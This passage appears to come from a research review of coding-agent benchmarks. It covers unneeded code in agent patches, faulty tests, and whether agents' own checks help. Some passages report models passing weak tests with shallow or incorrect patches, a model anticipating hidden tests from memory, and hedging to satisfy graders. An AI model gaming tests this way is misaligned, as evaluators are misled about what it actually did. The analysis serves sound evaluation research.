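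The 77 patches also give some of the best evidence on whether agents change too much. In 21 of them, the agent's patch behaved differently from the developer's because the agent had changed something the developer left alone. Only 4 differed because the agent had left out a change. Of the 21, 13 added handling for things like special inputs or extra safety checks, and the other 8 altered the program's logic in places the developer hadn't touched. The gap is partly a selection effect, since a patch that leaves out something important usually fails the tests and never enters the sample.

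Additions rarely made a patch incorrect. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 fixed the issue in a way that broke existing behaviour, 6 were partial fixes, 2 contained plain errors, and 3 were incorrect because of a change unrelated to the issue. One of those 3 repeated an existing line of Django's code, which put duplicate entries in a list.

Two later projects wrote new tests for the whole benchmark. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first used a language model to write tests for code that the developer patch affects but the original tests never run. It then generated faulty versions of the developer patch that still passed the tests, and added more tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the Verified leaderboard, 19.78% failed the new tests. The average resolve rate fell by 14.56 points. The leading agent's rate fell from 78.80% to 62.20%,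 which moved it from first place to fifth.

Yu and colleagues also looked at 100 of the newly failing patches by hand. They classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that covered the main case but missed others. Most of the rest mishandled data types or boundary values. The researchers describe these patches as shallow and suggest that training on test-passing rewards encourages them, though they ran no training experiment. If they are right, test rewards can also produce patches that do too little.

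Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, used a similar method under the name PROBE. They made small changes to the developer patch that altered its behaviour and checked whether the original tests noticed. For 77% of the tasks in Verified, at least one altered version still passed. They then wrote 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks, and the resolve rates of ten leading agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. (Their paper cites the 29.6% figure above as a rate of incorrect patches, which overstates what the original study found.)

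Their main example is a Django task about `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to place in a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and has to undo the escaping first. The developer updated both functions. An agent called Trae updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the tests check only that function's output. Trae's patch fails a test that runs the two functions together. Favouring the smaller patch would have meant choosing the wrong one here.

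Stricter tests can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests required details specific to the developer patch, and they corrected those tests before reporting their main results. When they excluded those tasks, the average drop was 11.22 points. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write such tests without manual correction. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 88.57% of incorrect patches but passed only 50.20% of correct ones. In this benchmark, "correct" means passing the official tests, so some of the disagreements may be due to faults in the official tests. In one case, however, the generated test required an error for an empty setting, which neither the issue nor the official tests required.

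Stricter tests may also give defensive code a greater advantage. In another Django task, the issue asked to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The developer's code converts the password to text first. Yu and colleagues found 25 agent patches that left out the conversion and passed, because the original test only used passwords that were already text. Those patches fail their new test, which uses other types. The new test detects a real difference from the developer's patch, but it also favours an agent that converts and checks every value it handles, whether or not the issue mentions it.

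### Correct patches that fail

Faulty tests can also fail a correct patch. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks for their difficulty, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks still make up about 16% of it.

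In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a particular implementation. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. Writing more code doesn't help here unless the agent guesses the name.

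In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't ask for. The sympy pull request behind one of these tasks fixed three separate issues with the same function, but the task description includes only one of them. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue described and then failed the tests for the other two. An agent gets credit for this task only if it also fixes the issues that the description leaves out.

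A score can directly reward unrequested work in this way, but the effect is modest. The 18.8% comes to about 26 tasks, worth 5.2 percentage points on Verified if an agent fails them all without the extra work and passes them all with it. In the sympy case the extra work was also useful, since the project's own developers had done it, and it was unrequested only in the sense that the issue text didn't ask for it. But an agent can't see which neighbouring changes the hidden tests cover, so a habit of making such changes would add unneeded code on other tasks.

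Agents can also pass these tasks from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors had considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1, and then added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." That remark fits the hedging hypothesis, but it is only one example, and the model didn't need to cover several guesses because it was recalling the real change.

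OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified after this audit, and later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed 200 of them as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

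Some tests on Pro are too strict, and some prompts are misleading or leave out requirements that the tests enforce. In one task, the prompt shows an output line that begins with one space, but the hidden test expects two. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the label the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the review by researchers and agents.

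These audits weaken METR's assumption that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the grader. If some of those patches were good, the maintainers' scores should be higher and the gap smaller. METR repeated its analysis with the error rate from its own small check and got similar results, but that check did not use a random sample or focus on the hard tasks where OpenAI found the faults.

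### Incorrect patches in the 24-point gap

The stricter tests give a rough idea of how much of METR's 24.2-point gap comes from incorrect patches. Such patches inflate resolve rates by about 6 points in the first study of Verified and by 14.56 points in *SWE-ABS*, which is between a quarter and three-fifths of the gap. The drops of 4.2% to 9.0% that Li and colleagues measured would put the share near the lower end.

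These shares are approximate, partly because the audits covered all 12 projects and mostly different agents, while METR covered three projects and five models. Maintainers who read a patch without running tests will also miss some faults that a new test exposes, so they probably accepted some of the incorrect patches. If so, incorrectness explains less of the gap than the comparison suggests. But maintainers can also notice errors that none of the new tests cover.

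That leaves roughly 10 to 18 points for everything else, including style, project standards, unneeded code, and disagreement that the adjustment didn't remove. No published count separates these, so unneeded code could account for most of the remainder or very little of it. Rejection counts are also a poor guide to how common unneeded code is. METR recorded only the main reason for each rejection, so a patch that was both wrong and bloated may count only as wrong. A maintainer may also accept a patch despite a few needless lines.

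## How much of an agent's patch is unneeded

METR's rejection counts don't measure how much unneeded code the patches contained, so other researchers have examined the patches themselves. The simplest method compares the length of an agent's patch with the developer's, and by that measure agents write about twice as much. A more careful method removes each part of a patch in turn and reruns the tests. On small bug fixes, it shows that most of the additional material is tests and documentation. Whether agents also write more unneeded code than developers depends on how "needed" is defined.

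### Patch length as a measure

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared successful patches by 28 systems from the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' patches for the same tasks. They divided the number of lines inserted and deleted in each system's patch by the number in the developer's patch, then averaged these ratios over all the tasks the system had solved. All 28 systems changed more lines on average than the developers did. The median system changed 121.78% more, or about 2.2 times as many.

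The averages range from 18% more lines, for a system called Agentless, to 15,143% more, for one built on the model GLM 4.6. Because these are averages of ratios, very short fixes can inflate them. If the developer changed two lines, and the agent made the same change but also left a 40-line test script, the agent's patch counts as 21 times as long.

Leftover tests and scripts explain much of the most extreme verbosity. Luo and colleagues checked by hand which patches edited tests or contained scripts for reproducing the bug. In the four systems that exceeded the developers by more than 1,000%, 79% to 100% of successful patches did at least one of these, a higher share than in any other system. The comparison also counts an agent's tests but leaves out the developer's test edits, so an agent that added the same test as the developer would look more verbose.

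The study also measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through the code. The median system added 44% more complexity than the developers did, which Luo and colleagues interpret as more branches in the production code. But the five systems with the most test and script edits also have the five highest complexity figures, in the same order, so the measure probably includes some test code too.

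Higher-ranked systems wrote longer patches. The 12 top-ranked systems averaged 223% more lines than the developers, and the 12 bottom-ranked systems averaged 118% more. (These averages match the figures for individual systems only without the four systems that exceed 1,000%.) The medians are 126% and 67%, so a few extreme systems don't explain the difference. But the groups also use different models. Some systems ran the same model in different harnesses, which allows a closer comparison.

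| Model | System | Tasks solved (of 500) | Lines changed, relative to developers | Solved patches with test or script edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless | 254 | +18% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AutoCodeRover | 231 | +21% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 168 | +1,009% | 136 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Lingxi | 373 | +82% | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Refact | 372 | +654% | 200 |
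| Claude 4 Sonnet | Moatless | 354 | +133% | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Augment | 352 | +192% | 38 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 333 | +691% | 43 |

For both models, the system with the longest patches solved the fewest tasks. Lingxi and Refact solved almost the same number, although Refact's surplus was eight times as large. Eight systems are a small sample, but they show that a harness can make patches much longer without improving the leaderboard score.

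In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) also found that passing patches tend to be more verbose than developers' patches. Some of the excess probably comes from how much freedom a harness gives the model. The paper distinguishes agents that follow a fixed sequence of stages, as Agentless does, from agents that choose their own commands. SWE-agent gives the model a command line, and so many more chances to create a file and leave it behind.

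Prompts that explicitly asked for a minimal change made little difference to patch length in the leaderboard data. Systems with such a prompt wrote patches 209% longer than the developers' patches, compared with 191% for systems without one. This is weak evidence that the instruction fails, since a team may have added it because its patches were too long. Luo and colleagues also found that systems that revised their patches over several rounds wrote patches 406% longer than the developers', compared with 96% for systems that did not. They describe all these results as associations.

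The developer's patch is also an unreliable standard for judging length, because the same agent can look wordy or terse depending on who wrote the reference patch and how. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6's patches with the reference patches on 1,083 tasks that the model solved, from five benchmarks. Its typical patch was about as long as the reference on SWE-bench Verified, longer on FeatBench and shorter on FeatureBench. FeatureBench's creators made its tasks by deleting working code, and 33.8% of the lines in its reference patches are comments and documentation strings, which an agent can leave out and still pass.

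Shayanfar and colleagues also found that stronger Claude models stayed closer to the reference patch. The share of solved runs that edited between 0.8 and 1.25 times as many files as the developer was 17% for Haiku 4.5, 41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 54% for Opus 4.6. Each model solved a different set of tasks, so the trend may partly reflect the tasks. It is still the opposite of the pattern on the leaderboard, where the better systems wrote more.

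### Removing one block at a time

A patch's length doesn't show whether it needed its additional lines. Goel and colleagues at Microsoft tested this directly on 7,660 trajectories in which an agent solved its task, 6,728 from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE. All came from GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, running one of 18 models.

Their program first replays the agent's edits on the original files and records which step last wrote each line. If the result differs from the agent's submitted patch, they discard the trajectory. On Verified, 96.7% of trajectories replayed exactly. The program then splits the patch into blocks, each of which is either a run of neighbouring changed lines in one file or a whole new file. Each block counts as code, tests, documentation, configuration, or comments and formatting.

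Next, the program restores one block to its original state, keeps the rest of the patch and reruns the task tests. If a test fails, the patch needed that block. If every test still passes, the block is unneeded. After repeating this for every block, the program computes

needed share = needed blocks ÷ all blocks.

The paper illustrates this with an invented bug. The call `parse_date("")` raises an error when it should return `None`. The developer's fix adds two lines, and the task's test checks for `None`. An agent explores the code and reproduces the error with a script. While still investigating, it adds a type check on the input and a line of debug logging. Then it writes the fix, renames a local variable and deletes the script.

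The agent's patch has four blocks: the type check, the logging line, the fix and the renaming. When each block is removed on its own, the test fails only without the fix, so the needed share is 1/4. The script doesn't count because the agent deleted it before submitting.

Removing blocks one at a time can undercount or overcount the unneeded code. Suppose an agent adds a helper function that serves no purpose, and a line that calls it. Removing only the helper can break the call, which makes the helper look needed. If two checks do the same job, the patch still passes when either one is removed, so both look unneeded even though one must stay.

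The method also can't detect unneeded lines within a block. When a successful patch has only one code block, removing it brings the bug back, so the needed share is always 1, even if the block has 50 lines and the repair required only 5. Half of the developer patches on Verified have a single code block, as do 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's patches.

The main measure covers only code blocks because the grader ignores an agent's own tests. Goel and colleagues graded the developer patches the same way, since developers also write code that no test checks.

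### What the surplus consists of

Measured by length, the results agree with the leaderboard study. On Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer patch, but the ratio falls to 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone. A typical model therefore writes slightly less code than the developer did but far more of everything else.

Goel and colleagues count an edit as extra if it changes a test file or if the task's tests pass without it. On Verified, 61% of the extra edits are tests, 21% are code, 13% are documentation, and 5% are comments or formatting. On DeepSWE's feature requests, where patches have about six times as many blocks, 58% of the extra edits are code and only 26% are tests. Comparing patch lengths therefore overstates unneeded code mainly on the small bug fixes that dominate Verified.

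Many of the added tests are useful. The researchers planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the patched code from 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the task tests. In 5.2% of cases, a test that the agent had added or strengthened caught a bug that the task tests missed.

The added tests are less helpful when they cover unneeded code. Among patches that had both new tests and unneeded code, 37.8% of the test blocks referred to functions or variables that appear only in the unneeded code. A maintainer who wants to remove that code has to remove or rewrite those tests too.

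For code, the average needed share on Verified is 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no significant difference. The other three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE, the averages are 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers, and no model left significantly less unneeded code than the developers.

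About 26% of the agents' code blocks on Verified are unneeded (3,987 of roughly 15,200), counting the blocks from all patches together. The same count for developers gives 33%. The agents' needed share of 0.887 suggests a lower figure, about 11%, because it is an average over patches, including all the single-block patches that score 1 automatically. Most patches contain little unneeded code, but the larger ones contain a good deal.

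Models with nearly the same score can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the tasks on Verified and left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per solved task. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23, about 3.6 times as many. The harness affected this much less than it affected patch length. When Goel and colleagues compared Copilot CLI with Claude Code, another command-line agent, the needed share of the patch changed by at most 0.016 for each of the three models they tested.

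### A stricter definition of needed code

Some code that the task's tests don't need is still part of a proper fix. To find it, Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block being checked, and on the developer's version.

Removing an unneeded block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of the cases checked (3,151 of 3,559). Such a block might, for example, raise an error on an input that the tests never use. Reviewers therefore can't skip unneeded blocks on the assumption that they are harmless.

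The developer's version then shows whether the change was part of the real fix. For 35.5% of the unneeded blocks, the developer's code behaved like the agent's full patch, which suggests the agent correctly repaired something the tests don't cover. For 44.6%, the developer's code behaved like the patch without the block, so the agent had changed something the developer left alone. For another 8.4%, the results were mixed or matched neither version, and the remaining 11.5% made no difference to any script.

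Under a stricter definition, a block is also needed if removing it moves the program's behaviour away from the developer's. This raises the needed share from 0.887 to 0.925 for agents and from 0.864 to 0.970 for developers. Agents were 2.3 percentage points ahead of developers by the task tests alone, but they are 4.5 points behind under the stricter definition. Twelve models now fall significantly below the developers, and none is above them.

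This reversal is the main weakness of the claim that agents' code is as necessary as developers' code. But the stricter definition favours developers, because it uses their patch as the standard. Any developer block that changes the program's behaviour automatically counts as needed, even if nobody asked for the change, while an agent's block has to match the developer's choices.

If every change in behaviour counts as needed for both agents and developers, agents are 0.8 points ahead. That definition is too loose, because it includes unrequested changes that a maintainer might object to. The ranking of agents and developers depends on the definition (the three results are +2.3, −4.5 and +0.8). Under all three definitions, most code blocks in successful patches do something, but under the stricter definition about 18% of agents' code blocks on Verified are unneeded.

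Human judgement could settle more of this, but Goel and colleagues do not yet have labels for the 80 blocks they prepared for people to mark as required or excessive. As a substitute, they checked whether unneeded blocks lie outside every function that the developer changed, and 43% do. Their measure identified such blocks moderately well, scoring 0.718 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.478 for block size.

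### Unneeded code and the resolve rate

If test-based scores reward excess, models with higher resolve rates might be expected to write more unneeded code. The DeepSWE results fit this hypothesis better than anything else in the study. Across 17 models, the correlation between resolve rate and needed share is −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. On Verified, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero (−0.10).

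Part of the correlation could arise because stronger models solve harder tasks, which require more code and leave more room for unneeded code. To account for this, Goel and colleagues compared each model's needed share with the average of all models on the same task. The correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.52.

Among the seven GPT models, the needed share falls almost steadily as the resolve rate rises, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect differences between companies. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 21.2% of the tasks, and its needed share was 0.023 above the average for those tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 67.3%, and its needed share was 0.033 below average. But a high resolve rate doesn't require more unneeded code. Kimi K3 solved 66.4%, almost as many as Astra, and its needed share was 0.032 above average.

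These correlations can't show that unneeded code causes a higher score, or that optimizing for the score causes unneeded code. Newer models differ from older ones in size, training data and training methods, any of which could raise the resolve rate and, separately, lead to longer code. Seventeen models from a handful of companies are also too few to separate these causes.

The correlation may also come partly from DeepSWE's tests, which check only part of what a requested feature should do. A model that implements the request more fully, or handles errors that a user would meet, writes more code that isn't needed to pass the tests, so some of the "unneeded" code from stronger models could be good work. The researchers didn't apply their stricter definition to DeepSWE, where even the developers' own patches have a needed share of only 0.785.

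The study also examined only successful patches, which limits what it can show about whether scores reward extra code. Removing any one unneeded block from a successful patch leaves the result unchanged, so that block added nothing to the score on that task. But a habit of writing extra code could still raise an agent's score across many tasks. Suppose an agent covers three readings of an issue, as in the earlier hedging example, and the hidden tests check the second. The code for the second reading counts as needed, and the code for the other two as unneeded. The method identifies the wasted guesses but doesn't show that guessing helped the agent pass. It also leaves out tasks where the extra code broke something and the patch failed.

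An experiment could test whether extra code affects an agent's resolve rate by varying how much of it one agent writes on the same tasks while keeping everything else fixed.

### Earlier and later models on the same tasks

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4 with the later Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with the later DeepSeek V3.2, on tasks that both models in a pair solved, which removes the effect of task difficulty. All four models ran in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, with a limit of $0.50 per task.

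In each family, the newer model solved more tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 and Sonnet 4 solved 108, while DeepSeek V3.2 solved 133 and R1 solved 79. The two Claude models had 71 solved tasks in common, and the two DeepSeek models had 56.

On these shared tasks, the median Claude patch shrank from 6 changed lines to 3, while the median DeepSeek patch grew from 4 to 6.5. Both differences are statistically significant. A higher resolve rate therefore came with shorter patches for Claude and longer ones for DeepSeek. However, the models in each pair differ in more than age, since Sonnet and Opus are different tiers of Claude, and R1 and V3.2 differ in design.

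Sun and colleagues also checked the quality of the patches with two programs that inspect code without running it. CodeQL looks for patterns that suggest security, reliability or maintenance problems. CodeScene scores how easy the code is to maintain. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither program showed a significant difference between the older and newer model in either family.

This is weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because the test had very little power. For CodeQL, the two Claude patches received the same result on 66 of the 71 shared tasks. Even if the other five pairs had all favoured the same model, the p-value would have been 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For DeepSeek, the lowest possible p-value was 0.125.

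The developers' patches also show the limits of such tools. CodeQL rated 50.5% of them as making the code worse, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% of the models' patches. CodeScene's figure for the developers' patches was 19.6%, within the models' range of 15.8% to 26.3%. These tools may detect real faults, but the projects had accepted the developers' patches, so CodeQL's ratings are a poor guide to what a maintainer would accept.

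Longer patches tended to score worse on maintainability. The correlation between the number of changed lines and the number of problems CodeScene reported was between 0.30 and 0.48 for three of the four models. Harder tasks probably require both longer patches and more complicated code, so length may not be the cause.

The researchers also measured processor time and peak memory while the benchmark's tests ran, and any extra code the newer models wrote hardly affected either. The newer Claude model's patches used a median of 0.05 seconds more processor time (0.7%) and 4.5 MiB more memory (2%). The DeepSeek patches differed even less.

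### When agents write unneeded code

Leftover debugging code would be the easiest kind of unneeded edit to deal with, because a harness could delete it before submission. Before their main experiments, Goel and colleagues recorded a prediction that it would make up at least 40% of the unneeded edits. They then used simple rules and a language model to classify the step that last wrote each block, for instance as an attempt to reproduce the bug or as part of the fix.

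Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on Verified (3.9%) came from debugging steps, while 83% came from steps for writing the fix and 11% from steps for revising it. The type check and the logging line in the `parse_date()` example are therefore not typical. The variable that the agent renamed while polishing its solution is closer to what real patches contain.

Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code blocks in fix steps, which is roughly what one would expect because they wrote about 86% of all blocks in those steps. The 83% therefore doesn't mean that agents are especially wasteful when they write the fix. About a quarter of the code from fix steps was unneeded, compared with 29% of the code from revisions. The method assigns each block to the last step that touched it, so debugging code that an agent later reworked counts as part of the fix.

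Stopping when the agent's own tests first pass would remove little of the unneeded code, because most of it is already there by then. In 62% of the trajectories where those tests all passed at some point, the agent kept editing afterwards. When the researchers reverted 3,031 of these patches to when the tests first passed, the number of code blocks fell only from 7,419 to 7,269, and the needed share rose from 0.700 to 0.710. Most later edits changed only tests, documentation or configuration, or cancelled each other out.

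### Removing it afterwards

A harness could also clean up a finished patch, but it can't use the hidden task tests to decide what to remove. Goel and colleagues tried two methods that don't need those tests. In a self-audit, they showed each patch to the model that wrote it, or to a closely related model, and asked it to justify every block and remove any it couldn't. In pruning, a program removed a block if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. They judged both methods by the stricter definition of needed code.

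| | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Share of removed code blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Share of unneeded code blocks removed | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still passed afterwards | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The self-audit misses about two-thirds of the unneeded code but rarely breaks a patch. Pruning finds about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removes were needed. Pruning also applies to fewer patches, because it needs a test command from the trajectory that can run on its own and passes reliably.

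The 89.1% pass rate makes pruning look safer than it is. The procedure never removes a patch's last code block, so it could not change the code in the 1,468 of 2,495 patches that had only one block. All the failures must come from the other 1,027 patches, about a quarter of which failed. Most of the wrongly removed blocks did something that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests checked. Removing only the blocks that both methods selected kept 98.3% of patches passing, but those blocks contained only 27.1% of the unneeded code.

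Luo and colleagues instead trained a 27-billion-parameter language model on pairs of long and short patches. Given the issue, the relevant code and a finished patch, the model writes a shorter version. Across four of the leaderboard systems, this took patches from an average of 242% longer than the developers' patches to 4% longer.

Rewriting the patches changed the number of solved tasks only slightly, from 1,300 to 1,328 across the four systems. It broke 93 patches that had passed and repaired 121 that had failed. Simply prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the patches reduced each system's total by between 29 and 44 tasks.

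Removing most of the additional lines didn't lower the score, which suggests that few of the original passes depended on them and that these four systems could have scored as well with much shorter patches. This evidence is limited because the second model could also correct mistakes in the fix, and those corrections may have offset passes lost through shortening. Some of the deleted lines were presumably tests and scripts, which the grader already ignored.

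## Whether extra checking helps an agent pass

The grader ignores an agent's own tests, but running them can change the score if a failing test leads the agent to correct its fix. Checking also uses tokens and time, which the resolve rate doesn't measure.

### How often agents write tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 3,000 were public leaderboard runs in which six models each attempted all 500 tasks. The models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives them only a command line. Its prompt includes advice to test edge cases, but the model decides whether and how to test.

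| Model | Tasks with new test files | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models with the highest resolve rates all wrote test files less often than the other three. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote one, yet it came within 2.6 points of the leader. An agent can therefore score well without writing test files, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether writing tests helps any one of them. GPT-5.2 may also have checked its work in ways the researchers didn't count, such as one-line checks or runs of the project's existing tests. They counted only complete new Python files with test-like names.

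Comparing solved and unsolved tasks also doesn't show whether extra checking helps. When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved. The extra testing probably didn't cause the failures, since an agent that can't find the fix has more reason to keep testing.

Many of these files look more like debugging scripts than tests a project would keep. The five models other than GPT-5.2 wrote 44,196 print statements that display a value from the running program, and only 8,796 assertions. An assertion raises an error if its condition is false, but a print statement only displays the value, so the agent has to notice a wrong value itself.

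### Asking for tests and forbidding them

For the other 2,000 trajectories, Chen, Peng and colleagues changed the prompt for four models and reran the same 500 tasks. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per task. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts, and removed the advice about edge cases from their prompts.

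| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent switched as told | Tasks solved, before and after | 95% interval for the change (points) | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
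| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

The number of solved tasks did not change by a statistically significant amount for any model, while token counts changed significantly for every model except Gemini. With Kimi, the agent made 35.4% fewer model calls, and the average call was 27.5% shorter. Each call normally includes the whole trajectory so far, so a test file and its output add tokens to every later call.

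The intervals don't rule out a real loss. Kimi's extends to a loss of 6.4 points, or 32 tasks, and both models that were told not to write tests solved fewer tasks afterwards. The experiment also couldn't detect small effects. Kimi solved 43 tasks only with the new prompt and 56 only with the old one. With 99 tasks changing outcome, the difference would have had to reach 21 tasks, or 4.2 points, to be significant at the 5% level, even without a correction for testing four models. A two-point gain like agent B's in the earlier invented example would not have been significant. Kimi and DeepSeek together had 91 gains and 113 losses, a difference that is not significant either (exact test, p-value about 0.14).

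Many of these changes are probably due to chance. GPT-5.2 gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. The researchers ran each prompt only once per task, so they couldn't separate the prompt's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Some of the original runs also used an older version of the harness or a different service to reach the model.

Kimi also wrote test files on 151 tasks after being told not to, so its score might have fallen further if it had fully obeyed the ban. The agents could still run existing tests and short checks from the command line, so the experiment estimates only the value of writing new test files.

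### Selecting a few existing tests

A small set of relevant existing tests has produced clearer gains. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) introduces TestPrune, which selects such a set for each issue. A language model first predicts which functions are at fault and which ten test files are most relevant. TestPrune runs those files and records which lines of the suspect functions each test executes. It then repeatedly picks the tests that execute the most lines not yet covered. On average, it keeps 9 tests from a project with roughly 10,000, and they take 52 seconds to run instead of 24 minutes.

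The researchers gave two agents a tool that runs the selected tests, and told them to use it at the start and again after drafting a patch. With the tool, Trae Agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 351 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 325. SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4 solved 186 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, up from 170. Both gains are significant at the 1% level. The average cost per task fell by 8% for Trae Agent and 23% for SWE-agent.

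In one Django task, Trae Agent's first patch broke an existing test that loads an empty directory. The agent saw the failure and corrected the patch, which then passed the grader. But some of the gain came from better information rather than checking. In another task, SWE-agent found the faulty function through the selected tests and used them as a pattern for reproducing the bug.

The selected tests probably overlap with the grader's pass-to-pass tests, so an agent that runs them may learn part of its result before submitting. Running existing tests adds nothing to the patch, so any resulting gain in score doesn't require a longer patch.

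With TestPrune, Trae Agent solved 43 tasks it had previously failed but failed 17 it had previously solved. SWE-agent gained 24 and lost 8. The losses happened mainly because the selected tests missed the bug, so they all passed and the agent stopped too early.

### How reliable an agent's own checks are

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' checks are right. They ran ten agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and used language models to identify the point in each trajectory where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official grader to see whether the solution was correct before the agent checked it.

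Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of those. Multiplying these two averages suggests that agents caught and repaired about 30% of their wrong first solutions. Passing the agent's own checks was weak evidence that a solution was correct, since only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

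Working past the first complete solution still raised final accuracy by an average of 25.4 points, with gains of 14.6 to 36.5 points across the ten agents. This is strong evidence that later work can raise a score, because it compares two points in the same run. However, the gain includes everything the agents did after that point, not just the checks. It would also be too large if the language models identified solutions as complete too early. Terminal-Bench tasks also differ considerably from the small bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, where agents may have less to gain.

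### Making agents check more

A harness can also force more checking. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of doing this with seven models in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. For SWE-bench Verified, they ran about 30 tasks three times each per model and method. The average resolve rate without any of the methods was 70.9%.

| Kind of checking | Change in average resolve rate (points) | Cost relative to no added checking |
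|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first prompt | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the run | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Intervention when the agent tries to finish | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 for versions that reject the work |
| Review by a separate model | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

Each average covers about 600 runs, so the standard error of these differences could be up to 2.6 points, and the smaller gains could be noise. The same instruction to verify raised the average by 3.9 points when placed in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, but lowered it by 1.1 points when placed at the end of the user's request.

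The largest gain from an intervention at the end, 6.2 points, came from a harness that rejected the agent's work early enough to leave time for repairs. A team that adopted this method would move up the leaderboard, which wouldn't show the roughly 50% increase in cost. The method may also lead to longer patches. When Zhang and colleagues used a similar rejection on Terminal-Bench, the agents changed files afterwards in 86% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. The study measured accuracy and cost but not patch size, so it can't show how many of the later edits were necessary.

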